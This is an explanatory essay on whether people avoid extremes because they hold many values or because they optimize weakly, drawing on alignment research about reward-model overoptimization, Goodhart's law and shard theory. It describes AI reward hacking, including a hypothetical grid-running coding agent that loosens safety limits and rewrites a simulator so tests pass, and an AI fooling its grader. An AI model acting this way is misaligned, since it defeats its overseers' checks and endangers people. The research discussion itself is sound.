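# Do people avoid extremes because they hold many values, or because they are weak optimizers?

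## Why people rarely push one goal to the extreme

Most people could pursue some of their goals much further than they do. Someone who wants to be fit may run three times a week. They know that two sessions a day, weighed meals and a strict bedtime would make them fitter, but they also want to see their friends and keep their job, and some evenings they would rather lie on the sofa. People treat money, tidiness and charity similarly. Moderation here means stopping well short of the most extreme pursuit one could attempt.

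The reasons for it have become a matter of dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some researchers there use human beings as a guide to how powerful learned agents will behave, so it matters to them what keeps human beings in check. On the optimist reading, people are moderate because their values are plural, satiable and tied to contexts. On the pessimist reading, people are moderate because they lack the capability, time or self-modification to go further. To an optimist, the runner has found roughly the life that suits them. To a pessimist, the runner has never had the means to find out what they would do with fewer limits. (The researcher Steven Byrnes has a third explanation, which turns on people's wish for approval.)

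### Where the dispute began

The argument took its present form in June 2022, when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* on the forum LessWrong. The writer asked why alignment researchers seemed to take for granted that an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would have one final goal that nothing it learned could ever change. Its other abilities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, would be tools for serving that goal. The writer later named such an agent a wrapper-mind.

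Nostalgebraist pointed out that humans have no such structure and surpassed the other apes without it. People's goals change, and they often welcome the change. Some people who grew up eating meat come to care about animals and stop eating them. A believer who loses faith can no longer strive to serve God and needs something else to do. Every mathematician who loves the subject once didn't know that higher mathematics existed. Some people have children because they expect parenthood to give them values they do not yet hold.

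These examples are stronger evidence against fixed goals than against extreme ones, since a convert can be just as single-minded about a new goal. Another of nostalgebraist's remarks is more relevant to moderation. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that maximized anything would seek it eagerly. People seek power less than that, and those who do seek it often want it for its own sake. A pessimist can answer that most people have never had an easy and safe chance to gain much power.

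### Many values

Optimists' simplest explanation is satiation, in which a motive weakens as a person satisfies it. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land hoards oxygen. That example comes from two pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that satiation prevents extremes only if it applies to every preference. People's desires for wealth, acclaim and a better world are much less satiable than their desire for oxygen, and adding an insatiable preference to a satiable one makes the sum insatiable.

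A little arithmetic makes the argument clearer. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that choosing well means choosing the highest number. Suppose somebody's utility is

U = min(x, 10) + 0.001y

where x is the amount of oxygen and y the amount of wealth. Up to ten units, oxygen counts for a thousand times as much as wealth. Beyond ten it adds nothing, and every spare resource goes to y. The tiny weight on y makes no difference once y is the only thing left to improve. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a goal can fail to satiate because the agent is never quite certain of having achieved it. A mind that wanted only to paint one car red could still spend without limit on checking the paint, and on defences against anyone who might repaint it.

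An optimistic explanation is that people's values compete. Getting richer takes time away from friends, and past some point it may also require lawsuits, lies or a move to another country. If a person minds these things, and minds them more as they add up, they will stop pursuing wealth at some point even though they would always like more. The formula leaves out these competing concerns, and we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether real motives include them at every scale.

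Motives may also depend on context, so that they are strong in one situation and nearly absent in another. Shard theory, an account of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in September 2022, is based on this idea. They assume that most of the cortex starts life wired more or less at random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and that simple inborn circuits deliver reward, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. In their example, a baby sips apple juice from a pouch, the sugar triggers a reward, and she becomes more likely to grab a pouch she can see. Once she has some model of the room, she may turn round for a pouch behind her, and the next reward strengthens the turning as well. After many repetitions, she has a cluster of habits that all favour plans ending in juice. Pope and Turner call this cluster a shard, meaning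 a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. An adult has many shards, which jointly determine a plan through a process that Pope and Turner compare to bidding.

The reward strengthened the baby's thoughts about juice. So the grown shard favours juice, and gives her no particular reason to want a wire in her brain that triggers the reward circuit directly. A shard also has the most influence in situations like the ones that formed it. Most people would ruin good shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this to people having learned to help children face to face. They explain in the same way why a shopper avoids the sweets aisle. The shopper knows that seeing the sweets will trigger a desire that is now inactive, whereas an agent with one consistent ranking of sweets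 and health would just walk past the shelf. Turner goes further in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, arguing that a value can guide a life well without holding in every frame of mind.

Pope and Turner fitted this account to familiar behaviour after the fact, and they called the story of the baby speculation. The account is also incomplete. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope discussed an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths until the rats fled the sprayer. When the researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although nothing had ever rewarded them for seeking salt. Pope attributes this to some simple survival switches in the genome, which can point an animal at things it has learned about.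 So at least part of the rise and fall of appetite is inborn, and a chemical signal can reverse a motive without any new learning.

### Missing means

Pessimists start from what people do when a goal takes little effort. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people who seem lazy will scramble for resources in a board game. The same people do not make a billion dollars, but nobody has offered them a way to do it that feels easy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe a conversation they have had several times with people who claim to have no vast ambitions. They ask whether the person would consider wiping out malaria with the help of a friendly genie, which grants what the person really meant and warns of the side effects, worst first.

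Many people would presumably have a genie get rid of malaria if it listed the side effects first, so living quietly doesn't prove that a person wants little. But because they could refuse if the side effects conflicted with their other values, those who accept haven't sacrificed those values to get rid of malaria. The example therefore supports the view that capable people would change the world a lot, but leaves open whether they would do so for the sake of a single goal.

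People have limited time as well as limited talent. Comparing plans takes time, so even a keen planner settles on one early. Yudkowsky and Soares answer anyone who finds this reassuring with the example of a very lazy person who sees a fair chance of creating a tireless servant. The person's laziness is real, but it gives them a reason to build something that isn't lazy at all.

People also have limited power over their own minds. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, answered nostalgebraist's question with the case of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Alice and the werewolf want different things. If Alice grew strong enough, she would chain the werewolf up or cure herself, or the two would agree to merge into one agent with a compromise goal, because undoing each other's work wastes effort on both sides. Ordinary people have a milder version of this problem.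 Someone may set an alarm at night and switch it off in the morning, but they can't get rid of either the self that wanted to get up or the self that wants to sleep. On this view, changeable goals are a sign of weakness, and an agent that could edit itself would make its goals consistent.

Pope, who answered the same question from the optimist side, agreed with part of this. In his contribution to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, he accepted that sufficiently intelligent parts of a mind should negotiate a joint policy in which no value could gain without another losing, and that the whole mind would then act as though it had a utility function. He thinks the many values would survive within that function. The remaining disagreement is whether a mind that had reconciled its human values in this way would still hold back or, like the person with enough oxygen, would find one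 value it could still increase.

### Why present behaviour fits both readings

A woman might work forty hours a week and then go home because she wants many things and is good at getting them, or because she wants money above all and is bad at getting it.

There is a mathematical version of this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into conduct and contains all of the person's skill and bias. Conduct, written π, is what the planner makes of the reward:

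p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's conduct (π) and wants to infer the planner (p) and reward function (R) behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any conduct and any reward function, some planner produces that conduct from that reward function. Their one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the conduct whatever the reward function is.

The paper's surprising result is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such contrived ones. One can suppose that the woman wants nothing and her planner merely produces her behaviour, or that she is perfectly rational from moment to moment and wants exactly what she happens to do. Both descriptions are absurd, but each is about as short as a description of her behaviour alone, so both are simpler than any sensible account of her values and failings. Any sensible account also has an opposite that is nearly as simple,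 in which she wants the reverse of everything and plans to get as little of it as possible.

More observation would not solve the observer's problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. The observer needs an assumption about the planner or the reward that the behaviour itself does not supply. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational. When someone wins the lottery, for instance, people assume that the money changed what the winner could do but not what the winner wanted. That is reasonable, though not certain. The same assumption would be wrong for a drug that works on appetite, since the drug is meant to change what the person wants.

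### Two meanings of "extreme"

People call a life extreme when nearly all of its time and money go into one goal, as with a monk or an Olympic swimmer. They also call a plan extreme when it scores very well on some measure but is bad by common sense. Such a measure is a proxy, meaning a measure or aim that usually matches what people want but can diverge from it.

*Don't Over-Optimize Things* gives the example of Bob, who has to get Alice from one city to another and tries to minimize the travel time. A taxi or a train would do, but he keeps looking and finds a helicopter, with a driver who speeds to the helipad, for a total of 57 minutes. By paying landowners to let the helicopter land closer, he gets the time under 55. Eventually he considers a jet that takes off from the street, with a skydiving instructor to bring Alice down on the hotel roof. Bob's plans get worse as he optimizes more,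 because Alice wanted a short journey but also cared about staying alive, staying within the law, and the price once it ran into thousands. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target when someone pursues the proxy hard.

Bob's trouble grew with his optimization power, which is how strongly an agent can select among possible outcomes, for instance by comparing many plans. His first ideas were common ones, which are common because they usually work. *Don't Over-Optimize Things* recommends either finding out more about what Alice wants or taking the first pretty good option.

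Weak optimizers can go wrong in this way too. *The natural state is Goodhart* points out that passengers say they want legroom and punctual flights, then book from a list the website has sorted by price. This mistake doesn't require great intelligence, only a measure that is easier to look at than the goal itself.

Devoting oneself to one goal is different from exploiting errors in how a goal is measured, and people can do either without the other. A monk may put his whole life into prayer without exploiting the errors of any measure, while a pupil can exploit a test's errors in one evening by memorizing last year's answers. So devotion to one cause does not show that someone is pursuing a proxy instead of the goal itself, and people with balanced lives can still make that mistake.

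### What depends on the answer for AI

Much of the worry about powerful AI comes from the idea that it would maximize one goal. Katja Grace explains in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an agent that always does whatever scores highest on one utility function has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. In her example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but they will fight over energy if either project might fail without enough of it.

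No physical machine can truly maximize, because there are too many possibilities to compute. Grace calls anything that falls short a pseudo-agent, including people, and imagines a rough spectrum of them. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, and a system that buys up research and founds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is far toward the other. She doubts that every system drifts in that direction, because an agent that tries to fix its muddled preferences may only move the muddle elsewhere.

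If people avoid extremes because they hold many values, powerful AIs with many learned values might stay open to doubt and persuasion, as nostalgebraist hoped. But if people are restrained only because they are weak optimizers, restraint in a weak AI is little evidence of restraint in a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce something like a superficial fix, which would fail as the system became able to cure diseases and alter itself. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers grant an AI's unintended wishes when they are easy to satisfy, so that the AI has less reason to work against the developers. How much this would help depends on whether the wishes stay small.

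Evidence has to come from cases of capability gain, meaning a large increase in an agent's resources, intelligence, time or power to change itself. Except in thought experiments, none of the eight cases considered here comes near the powers the pessimists have in mind, but each gives people something they normally lack. For instance, a lottery winner gets money, and a patient on an appetite drug gets a degree of control over hunger that willpower seldom provides.

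## Choosing among five plans or a million

The simplest capability gain is the ability to compare more plans. Suppose somebody who normally compares five ways to spend a bonus could compare a million, without judging any of them more accurately than before. Nobody judges plans perfectly, so a few of the million will look much better than they are, and the person will pick whichever looks best. A long search comes across the worst errors in the measure that guides it, which a short search rarely does. Pessimists think this is the main way a slightly wrong aim leads to an extreme result. If they are right, the sensible choices people make among five plans are poor evidence of what the same people would choose from a million.

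### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. To see why, write V for a plan's true value, X for the error in judging it, and S for the score that the chooser gives it:

S = V + X

Suppose that the errors average zero. Now compare the chosen plan, which has the highest score, with the best plan, which has the highest true value. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the best plan, or the chooser would have taken the best plan instead. The best plan's score equals its true value on average, because its error averages zero. And its true value is at least as high as the chosen plan's. Taking averages over many repetitions of the choice:

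S(chosen) ≥ S(best) = V(best) ≥ V(chosen)

Even if the estimate for each plan is unbiased, choosing the plan with the highest estimate can bias the result upward. On average, the chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high as its true value, and the two are equal only if errors in the estimates never change which plan wins.

In Smith and Winkler's illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and all of that is error. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then change the winner less often. (Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, replaced their original figures for this after finding a mistake in the simulation, but the pattern held.)

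Usually some plans are better than others. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The scores then also form a bell curve, and because variances add, its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.16, and the highest of a million averages 4.86. Multiplying each average by 1.41 gives the winning plan's average score.

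*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule for bell curves: a score's excess over the average divides between value and error in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are equal, so half of the excess is real value and half is error.

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
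| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The person with a million plans is about four times as disappointed as the person with five, but also about four times as well off. Larger errors do not reverse this. If the errors have a standard deviation of three, the person with a million plans overestimates the winner by nearly 14 on average, but the winner's true value still rises from 0.37 with five plans to 1.54 with a million. In this model, considering more plans always raises the winner's average true value, though by much less than it raises the estimated value.

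In *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, Muehlhauser (2011) recommends a remedy from Bayesian statistics. The chooser starts from a prior, meaning an expectation of how good such plans tend to be, and lowers high estimates towards it. In the example this means halving every score. This removes the disappointment, but the chooser still picks the same plan because halving every score leaves their order unchanged. The remedy changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others, and then the chooser has to know which ones.

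### Light and heavy tails

The example is reassuring because the bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible. An error above 5 turns up about once in 3.5 million plans, and an error above 10 about once in 10²³.

Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for every x above one. (These errors average 2 rather than zero, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change which plan wins.) About one plan in a hundred then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. The largest of five errors is typically a little under 3, so a plan can still win because its true value is high. The largest of a million errors is typically over a thousand and usually beats the second largest by hundreds, while the true values are hardly ever more than 5 from zero. True value therefore has almost no effect on which plan wins, and the winner is worth about zero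 on average, the same as a plan picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They model a stronger search as a higher threshold t, where the agent keeps only the plans that score above t. Suppose that value and error are independent, that the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense), and that the value has a sufficiently lighter one. As t rises, the expected true value of the remaining plans then falls back toward the average for all plans. If instead the error has a tail as light as the bell curve's and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

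The difference comes from how a very high score arises. With two bell curves, a score of 20 is about e¹⁰⁰ times more likely to combine a value of 10 with an error of 10 than a value of zero with an error of 20. With the 1/x² errors, the second combination is far more likely, because one plan in 400 has an error of 20 or more and a true value of 10 practically never occurs.

For someone who knows their errors are of this second kind, a fairly high score is still some evidence that a plan is good, but a score in the hundreds is evidence of a mistake. Their best policy is to take a plan that looks good and refuse one that looks too good to be true. People do something like this when they turn down an investment that promises to double their money in a month. Some moderation may therefore come from sensible distrust of one's own judgement, a possibility that the optimist and pessimist readings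 both leave out.

Search can also fail when all the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues describe a chooser who misjudges ordinary plans, those worth between −1 and 1, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The chooser judges all other plans perfectly. A score of around 10 could come from a true value ten standard deviations above average, but it is far more likely to come from an error of about five standard deviations on an ordinary plan. In a long enough search, the highest-scoring plan is almost always an overrated ordinary one.

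### Pushing a reward model too hard

AI developers ran into this problem when they began to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, which serves as a proxy for what people like.

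In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when someone optimizes hard against such a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of people, and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of these for testing, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they used two methods to search for answers that the proxies scored highly. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model itself.

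With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n the gold score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is about 0.9 for five answers and 3.6 for a million. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score suffered less damage when the proxy was larger or had been trained on more data.

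Independent bell-curve errors cannot produce such a fall, as the table above shows. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to strong search going outside the range on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will score longer answers higher even when the extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, using up to 30,000 sequences of text for each test, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also suspect that the errors are not independent of the true value, because whatever pushes the error up tends to make the answer worse.

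In 2022, Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the model that wrote the answers with one five times as large. Its first answers were better and it gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. They tried only two sizes, but the damage came from searching harder, and the more skilled model was no more prone to it. If people are similar, someone could become much more competent at what they already do without becoming more extreme.

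These models are several generations old, but the basic pattern has reappeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which fits the earlier point that proxies also mislead weak optimizers.

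### How much search knowledge can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the experiment with newer models and asked how much search a given amount of preference data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from anywhere between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts the researchers then selected among up to 8,192 answers each, and for every proxy they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection had reached. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain:

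gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the spread of the true values, K is the amount of search (the square of d in the earlier formula), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Search and knowledge each set a limit, and the lower limit applies. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search brings no gain and may do harm.

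The measured peaks grew roughly as the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. A plain logarithm fits the results for the smallest proxy about as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve. Aouad and colleagues liken the task to picking from independent bell-curve draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the worked example above. The same mathematics explains why 200,000 times as many plans made the chooser only four times better off.

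By analogy, someone who has learned what they like from a modest amount of experience is better off ending their search fairly early. Considering more plans would help only if they also learned more about what they want.

This doesn't explain why a long search would be dangerous. In the heavy-tailed case, the winning plan is only as good as a random one, and most people's random plans are harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) answers that pursuing a random objective is very different from acting at random. A robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen measure will rearrange the world into something nobody wanted, because most of the arrangements it can reach are worthless to people. In the paper's model, the harm comes from the agent's competence, so an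 incompetent agent is safe.

They give the example of a coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, so there are fewer shutdowns, and rewrites the simulator so the tests still pass. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An engineer could forbid both tricks, but not the many others that nobody has thought of.

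Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe measure for a very capable agent needs an enormous amount of information about what people want, because it has to identify good outcomes and good substitutes for any that turn out to be unattainable. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that even a measure containing very little information can improve on doing nothing if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. This formalizes the pessimist reading, in which a limited agent gets good results from a measure that would be disastrous for a stronger one.

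The main theorem assumes that the agent cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. People make such inferences easily, and someone who has never thought about flooding Lisbon knows at once that it would be bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the burden could still be huge, but they leave richer generalization to later work. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has a similar gap. It proves that catastrophic proxies exist under a wide range of tests, but does not estimate how often training would produce one.

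### Habit and search in people

A person making a choice considers something much closer to five plans than to a million, and those five are not a random sample. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of choosing. A direct optimizer works out the consequences of its options afresh in each situation and takes the best, as a chess program does when it searches through moves and replies. An amortized optimizer has learned from many past cases what tends to work and responds without a new search, which in everyday terms is habit. The learning takes a lot of computation, but every later choice reuses it.

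With more computing power, a direct optimizer can search further and may do something quite unlike anything it has done before, while a habitual one gets better at the kind of thing that worked in its experience, so its behaviour stays familiar. Millidge thinks shard theory essentially describes habitual agents, while the older fears about AI concern direct optimizers with unlimited computing power.

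People use both habit and planning. Millidge cites cognitive science research which found that people act almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar, when they are not concentrating, or when they are doing several things at once. When a problem is new and they have some mental energy, they can plan. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo also combine the two, using learned judgement to choose which moves to examine more closely. If human planning works similarly, habit supplies the few plans that a person compares, and the person has had plenty of practice judging plans like these.

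In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge argues that people rely heavily on habit because the brain is poorly suited to long chains of calculation, so planning even a few steps takes many rounds of slow thought. On this account, people depend on habits partly because they lack the capacity to search, even though those habits may look like the optimist's shards. Millidge also notes that more intelligent people tend to rely more on explicit reasoning, and that many people would like to bring more of their habits under deliberate control. Millidge takes this as circumstantial evidence that a mind led by habit might not stay that way as it grew more capable, although heavy reliance on explicit reasoning can cause problems that rules of thumb avoid.

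The same essay claims that people do not optimize very strongly for anything beyond basic drives such as hunger. One reader objected that start-up founders, professional athletes, researchers and people looking for a partner all optimize hard for ordinary human goals. The reader also expected that, given more knowledge, speed and time, they would want to rearrange most of the matter in the reachable universe. Millidge answered that even the most driven people are probably closer to the average person than to a true maximizer, but made no claim about what anyone would do with unlimited resources.

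The athletes show that hard search and ordinary ends can go together. But a sprinter's coach compares training schedules that resemble ones other sprinters have survived, and a stopwatch measures speed with very little error, so even a hard search turns up few bad surprises. Founders are a better test, because a founder who judges a company by its number of users has a much less reliable measure of success and more unfamiliar options.

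Having several values may also protect people from their own errors. Take the 1/x² errors again, and suppose that a person rejects any plan that looks bad on even one of nine values, so that overrating it on a single value is not enough to get it chosen. If the nine errors were independent, the chance that all of them exceeded 10 would be one in 10¹⁸, compared with one in a hundred for a single error. This protection would survive a large increase in search. But the errors are probably not independent, because one mistake can affect several values at once. A person who wrongly believes that an investment is safe will find it attractive out of greed, love of their children and a wish to give to charity.

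### Conditions for a harmful search

The pessimists' mechanism works only if the agent samples plans widely. A million variations on one idea share most of their merits and faults, so they are not independent. If 99% of the variance in both value and error is common to all of them, the average overestimate with a million plans is only 0.34, less than with five independent ones. The gain shrinks equally, so someone who considers only variations on what they already do avoids most of the overestimate but also loses most of the benefit of choosing. An agent may also avoid the worst plans on purpose, since Turner argues that a reflective agent will avoid thoughts likely to fool it.

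The mechanism also requires errors that have heavier tails than the true values, or that grow where the true value is poor. Heavy tails alone are not enough, because if value and error are independent and follow the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score, however heavy the tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and fortunes and discoveries may be too. If people's errors about such things are no more heavy-tailed than the things themselves, a plan that looks a thousand times better than usual has about an even chance of being that good.

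## A child who cares about working hard

Searching through a million plans is dangerous when the searcher scores every plan and picks the one with the highest score. Alex Turner doubts that people's values work as a way of scoring plans. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), he argues that values guide a person's search for plans, and that someone guided this way has no reason to look for plans that exploit their own mistakes.

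The main example in the argument is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She wants him to take his education seriously. Suppose she could either make him care about working hard or make him care, extremely strongly, about whether she judges him to be working hard. Turner calls the first boy "value-child" and the second "evaluation-child".

At age eight the two boys might behave identically, because a young child has few ways to convince his mother that he is working hard without actually doing so. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he can look for other ways. In Turner's example, the mother finds the gym teacher attractive and so overrates any plan that involves the teacher. Evaluation-child has a reason to discover this and exploit it, while value-child doesn't, because he cares about working hard. The mother could rely on evaluation-child only if she correctly judged every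 plan he could imagine, and he can imagine more plans each year.

So evaluation-child behaves well because he is a weak optimizer, which is how pessimists explain why people in general are moderate. Value-child is Turner's picture of a normal person. He becomes more capable by gaining self-knowledge. As he grows up, he works out what drives him and may be able to change it.

### A few thousand rules about candy

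Turner uses "value" to mean a shard, or learned influence on decisions. Someone who values doing well at school tends, in a range of situations, to favour plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. One pupil may care a little more about grades and practise exam tricks, while another may care a little more about learning and forget a quiz because she is reading a physics book that isn't on the syllabus. Both care about school and will probably do well.

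Turner's main example is a liking for candy, which he describes as a collection of small rules. Under one rule, a person grabs candy if it is in the middle of their visual field. Under another, they adopt getting candy as a subgoal if their hunger is above 50, their blood sugar is below 6 and a half-formed plan would make candy obtainable. Under a third, they salivate if somebody mentions candy and their hunger is above 20. The numbers are on made-up scales. Turner imagines a few thousand such rules, built up by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime.

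Somebody who lost the rule about salivating would still value candy, as would somebody whose rule responded to the word "sweets" or needed a hunger of only 14. Replacing candy with flowers in every rule would matter, because the person would then eat flowers when hungry. But no single rule has to be exactly right. By contrast, if a powerful search looks for the maximum of a formula that scores every conceivable outcome, the formula has to be right even about outcomes nobody has thought of.

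Turner illustrates how a value can fail in some situations by imagining a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays with his wife in a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he can avoid the house and try to get rid of the trait. Charles Foster, whom Turner quotes, points out that an influence learned in one context may not become active in another where people want it. The man can reliably stay kind by avoiding one house, but someone who suddenly became very rich or powerful would face many new situations in which their values might fail.

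### Maximizing a value as a type error

Programmers call it a type error when an operation receives the wrong kind of input, such as a request for the square root of a street name. Turner thinks "maximize my candy value" is a mistake of this sort. The candy rules take in a situation and put out a push towards some action:

situation → inclination to act

To maximize something, an agent needs a rule of a different form:

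outcome → number

The candy rules do not imply that two tonnes of candy are better than one. Someone could still look for whatever makes the candy neurons fire fastest, but it would probably be a freak stimulus, and finding it would not get them any candy.

If Turner is right, a man who eats a few pieces of candy and stops isn't trying to maximize candy, so he doesn't stop because he lacks the means to maximize it. That would make the pessimist reading much less appealing. But Turner concedes that the complaint is a little pedantic, since people who speak of maximizing their values usually mean doing as well as they can by what they care about. Pessimists need only this ordinary meaning. A person who seriously asks how to do as well as possible is asking for a ranking of outcomes, and may construct one even if their brain contained none before.

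rpglover64, a commenter on the post, had a different worry. What matters to everyone else is how the agent behaves, and behaviour may not change smoothly as the rules change. Someone could strengthen the candy rules little by little with no visible effect, until a plan to kill all humans and take their candy suddenly came out ahead. Turner agreed that such jumps could happen and called them a key source of danger. Many changes do not cause one, he added, and he would like to know which do. His claim that values tolerate imperfection is therefore well supported only for small changes in fairly ordinary circumstances.

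### How a mind avoids fooling itself

A person with no single score for plans can still overrate a plan, so the optimizer's curse applies to value-child too. Turner answers that choosing what to think about next is also a decision, and a person's values influence it like any other. In his example, he is choosing among three research projects and may wrongly reject the second because he is grumpy when he considers it. That error is modest, and he doesn't seek out larger ones.

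He then imagines an AI that wants to make diamonds. It could think about better methods of synthesis, or it could simulate, in detail, a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it that the simulation itself was producing huge numbers of diamonds. If the AI ran the simulation, it might rate that plan above all others. But an AI that understands its own weaknesses can predict that running it would lead to few diamonds, so it works on synthesis. An AI that wanted a high mark from a diamond grader would have every reason to run the simulation.

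In a comment Turner quotes, Vivek Hebbar described asking an imperfect judge to evaluate the plan of searching very widely and doing whatever the judge rates highest. If the judge knows its own faults, it will give that plan a low rating. Hebbar suggested that such an agent is loyal to an ideal utility function that its judgement only approximates. Turner sees no need for the ideal function and thinks people consist entirely of learned influences.

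Both versions protect an agent from its own measurement errors, but neither makes it moderate about its goal. Turner's imaginary AI refuses to deceive itself because self-deception would lead it to make fewer diamonds, and it could still be extremely devoted to making them. Turner's case against self-deception works the same way whether an agent has one value or several, so it doesn't especially support the view that people are moderate because they have many values.

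Turner also wrote an imaginary exchange in which Nate Soares objects that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself, and would turn down such an upgrade if it could foresee the result. This reply depends on the agent's foresight, because the agent would still accept a harmful upgrade if it could not predict the harm.

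The real Soares, posting as So8res, worried instead that training around diamonds would leave an AI with a jumble of aims that were only correlated with diamonds during training. The best way to satisfy those aims would probably be to fill the universe with something other than diamond. Self-knowledge wouldn't help, because the AI would be doing well by its own standards. A commenter whom Turner calls Steve made the same point about the AI's idea of a diamond. If that idea differs from the programmer's, an AI exploiting what the programmer considers a loophole would see only a clever way to make diamonds. Value-child will likewise be faithful to his own idea of hard work, which may not be his mother's.

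### The island

The most probing comment on Turner's post accepted his account of how an average person behaves most of the time, but denied that it describes people at their most effective. Suppose that a pandemic closes the school, and value-child goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island. She never disciplines him and keeps baking him cakes. He can hear the sea from his desk and can put off watching the recorded lectures indefinitely. He no longer has the lessons, teachers and classmates that his working habits depended on.

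The boy can tell himself that he means to work hard, imagine the coming week, notice that the cakes will be a problem and make a rule about them. To do this he needs "working hard" as a goal he can state, not just a set of urges that used to lead to hard work. If he had only habits, he would get little done until new rewards had slowly built up new ones.

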